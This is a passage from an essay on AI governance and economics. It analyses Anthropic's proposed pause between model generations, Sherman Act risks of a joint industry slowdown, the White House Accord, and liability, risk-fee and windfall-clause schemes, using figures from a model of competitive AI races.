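- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block unacceptable ones.
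- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop the training or release of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose specific levels.

The waiting period addresses the competition directly, because no firm loses its place if all of them wait. In a race through five generations of models, a 90-day wait after each of the first four would add up to about a year. The actual delay would be shorter, because developers could keep using older models while they waited.

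Anthropic also slowed down a little voluntarily. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and began testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two rivals it had been level with would reduce Anthropic's chance of winning from 33 to 31 percent, an expected loss of about $11 billion if the prize is $500 billion. The true cost is probably lower, because smaller research projects continued. According to Diario TI, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the pauses that followed accidents earlier in the year, though he described the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

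Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The essay also described how Anthropic was using its own AI to replace software it had bought from others, and shares in several software companies fell. Investors may have been responding to that news rather than approving of the delay.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

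Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing or a bare promise to produce less, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

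Under antitrust law, an agreement between competitors to improve AI more slowly could count as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save the agreement if a court sees it as nothing more than that.

Such an agreement might also be unlawful under the rule of reason. An American engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that a private group could not defend its agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have to make a similar argument to defend theirs.

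The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research ventures and standard-setting organisations from antitrust liability. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can be made to pay only the actual loss in damages, instead of three times the loss. Developers could therefore pool money for safety research with much less legal risk. But the act generally does not cover a promise by each member to do less research of its own, which a joint slowdown requires.

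Holland & Knight says a court would treat companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables quite differently from companies that agree on a timetable. A company may also slow down alone and hope that others follow, since the Sherman Act doesn't ban imitating a competitor without an agreement. If a law required every developer to wait 90 days, the companies could obey it without agreeing with each other.

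Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue, so full protection would probably need an act of Congress. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the carmakers' cartel

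Within a week, on September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which echoes the engineers' case.

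The subscribers accept that AI needs to slow down for safety. According to Tom's Hardware, they complain that the companies replaced individual accountability with collective restraint.

The subscribers may find it hard to prove that the companies made an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Altman's remark that the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption may help the subscribers. But a chief executive who endorses an essay has not necessarily promised his rivals anything, and Anthropic and Google both announced new models before the end of September. In the weeks after the filing, the suit remained a proposed class action, and no judge had ruled on whether the statements amounted to an agreement. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers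 may tell its executives to stop discussing the pace of development with rivals.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler in a way that made their cars worse for outsiders. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had met regularly to discuss systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and they agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. This assured each company that the others would not clean their exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so.

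Much of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust, whether or not they had bought a car. Competition could have helped them, because a company with cleaner cars might have won customers from the others. A pacing agreement, by contrast, is meant to make products safer. But AI companies that met to discuss safety standards could also agree on the cheapest tests that regulators would accept, and none would then have to worry that a rival might do better.

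The Commission found no problem with some of what the carmakers had discussed, such as a common design for the opening through which drivers add the fluid. A shared AI safety standard would likewise be easier to defend if it set a minimum that any company could exceed.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some of the strongest objections come from smaller AI companies. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere argues in the same report, WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a private slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few firms with the most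 computing power and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

A slowdown's design determines whether it protects the leaders. A freeze on every firm would keep a firm that is six months behind in that position. If firms had to stop only when their models reached a capability they could not yet make safe, the leaders would stop first and the others could catch up. Amodei's proposed law would use capability thresholds and apply only to frontier companies, which answers much of Bellamy's objection. A smaller company would still have to pay for evaluators and audits once it reached the frontier. Anthropic can easily afford $200 million a year for an evaluator, but that would exceed many start-ups' revenue.

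A more serious accusation is that safety could be a pretext for a cartel, which The American Conservative levels at Anthropic in particular. A typical cartel sells less so that it can charge more, but Gan points out that a limit on research would leave more computing power for serving customers, so firms could sell more of their existing models while improvements came more slowly. However, Gan's model contains no prices, so it cannot show that customers would benefit. Developers that no longer feared being overtaken might spend less on research and raise their prices.

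An agreement that covered prices or the amount of service would deserve much more suspicion than one that covered only the most dangerous research. Outsiders would also need to check that companies used the time an agreement gave them for safety work. Even an honest agreement might suit the companies better than the public, which is a good reason to let a government set the limit. Amodei conceded in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

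Other critics think an American slowdown would hand the lead to Chinese companies. Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about the idea. Amodei would slow China down too, by restricting its access to advanced chips and stopping its companies from copying American models without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He adds that any agreement with China must either be very reliably verifiable or be so limited that cheating would not threaten the United States militarily. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, goes further and wants both countries to negotiate a freeze on new models until they can be sure of keeping control.

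The objection is stronger against a long slowdown than a short one. If Chinese developers were a year behind, one 90-day wait would leave the American companies well ahead, but four such waits might use up the whole lead. Chinese developers that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat when those models stopped improving. An agreement with China would remove more of the danger, but such an agreement is far from complete. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

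### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of protection:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
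3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, although the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law. It does not limit how fast they develop AI or require them to publish their audit results. Unpublished audits do little to convince rivals that a company is holding back. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

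Gan finds that the accord could lower the risk in the model somewhat without slowing the race. In the main case, the racing firms devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and 50 percent to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If audits led every firm to devote 25 percent to safety, the firms would raise their capability research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the firms also followed the best common limit on research.

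The firms speed up because safety work makes moving faster less dangerous, while a lead is worth as much as before. Gan assumes the higher safety spending and does not estimate whether audits would produce it. Gan's firms also unrealistically ignore the income they would lose if they stopped serving customers, so real companies would probably speed up less. Still, the calculation shows why auditing safety work is a poor substitute for limiting speed.

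By early December the companies were still putting much of the accord into practice. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for setting up their controls. By January 31, 2027, they were to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to check whether a company has done what it promised, but the accord still has no penalty for missing them.

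### Sharing the bill

Other proposals would change what firms gain or lose but let each firm choose its own speed. One is shared residual liability, under which all frontier developers would help pay for an accident that cost more than the responsible firm could afford. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement. If the damage from a reactor accident exceeds the operator's insurance, the owners of other large reactors each contribute, up to a limit.

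Suppose four developers are worth $50 billion each, and one of them could cause an accident that does $200 billion of harm to outsiders. A security measure costing $300 million would lower the chance of this accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Because the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, the measure would save it only $250 million on average, so the firm does not buy it. Under shared liability, the measure would also save the three rivals a combined $750 million on average. They would then have good reason to inspect the firm and insist on the measure, or even pay for it.

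The careless firm has no more to lose than before, so the scheme works only if its rivals can see what it is doing and make it change. That requires contact between competitors that competition law discourages. The scheme also makes careful firms pay for harm caused by careless ones, and victims would still not be fully paid if the harm exceeded the developers' combined worth. It adds nothing for a catastrophe that would destroy all the firms anyway.

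### A fee on risk

A government could instead charge for risk in advance. A firm worth $50 billion could not pay for an accident that cost $1 trillion, but it could pay $1 billion for taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. The fee avoids the judgment-proof problem because the firm pays it whether or not the accident happens.

A fee that reflected only the danger to other developers would not stop a race. In Gan's model, firms that count all the danger they add to the industry still compete for the prize. They would slow to the pace the common rule requires only if each weighed the danger at eleven times the industry's loss. Losses to the public could easily be that large, so a fee that covered them might be enough. But to set the fee, the government would have to estimate a probability that experts disagree about enormously, and an estimate ten times too low would make the fee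 ten times too low.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles identified another difficulty. They found that a simple tax does not produce the best outcome when regulators cannot see what developers believe about the risk. In an invented example, a new system might cause $1 billion of harm, of which its developer would bear $200 million. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 percent, so the total expected loss is $100 million. If the developer agrees, it already takes $20 million of this into account, and a tax of $80 million makes it account for the rest. The table shows what happens if the regulator charges $80 million but the developer estimates a different chance of harm.

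| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | Loss it already counts | Tax | Lowest gain for which it releases the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $80 million | $82 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
| 30% | $60 million | $80 million | $140 million |

By the regulator's estimate, the system is worth releasing if it brings a gain of more than $100 million. The optimistic developer would release a system that brought only $90 million, while the worried developer would abandon one that brought $120 million. The regulator can't rely on asking developers what they believe, because they would all claim to be worried in order to pay less tax.

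Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend combining compulsory testing with liability. They find that this comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm. Tests give the developer and the regulator the same evidence, which should bring their beliefs closer together. However, a good test for whether an AI system will escape human control may be expensive or unavailable.

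### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a company's promise, made before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues set out the idea in 2020, mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI, but it can also make winning less important.

In the earlier race between two teams that each wanted only to win, both cut their safety level to 0.5. If the winner had to give a third of its prize to the loser, losing would be worth half as much as winning. Each team would then choose full safety, because it would have more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from being ahead. If the third went to charity instead, losing would still be worth nothing and the teams would take as much risk as before.

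Giving the money to the public helps more when firms also have existing businesses to lose. In Gan's model, cutting the prize to a third lowers the research share from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, wherever the money goes. This is a large effect for a rule that doesn't require anyone to measure risk or monitor training.

It is hard to get the leading firms to sign such a clause. A firm that expects to win has the most to give up, and one that signs alone becomes less attractive to investors than its rivals. Some versions apply only to profits above 1 percent of world output, which is more than $1 trillion a year, so they would not slow firms competing for $500 billion. Companies could also hide their profits in subsidiaries. A tax on very large AI profits would bind every firm within a government's reach, including those that refused to sign, but not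 foreign competitors. Neither a clause nor a tax would do much to slow a leader who wants power more than money.

### What the law already requires

The laws now in force mostly make developers assess and disclose risks. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers and restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

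California's SB 53, the law on safety plans and incident reports that Anthropic endorsed, normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. This protects people who never chose the system, but the duty falls on employers, not developers.

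None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The American fines are also tiny compared with the value of a lead. In Gan's model, a month's lead would be worth about $8 billion if the prize were $500 billion, roughly eight thousand times California's maximum penalty for a violation. So a company that obeyed these laws would do so mainly to protect its reputation, to avoid lawsuits or because it wanted to. Amodei wants a federal law that sets a minimum states may exceed and leaves compliant companies liable if they fail to take reasonable care.
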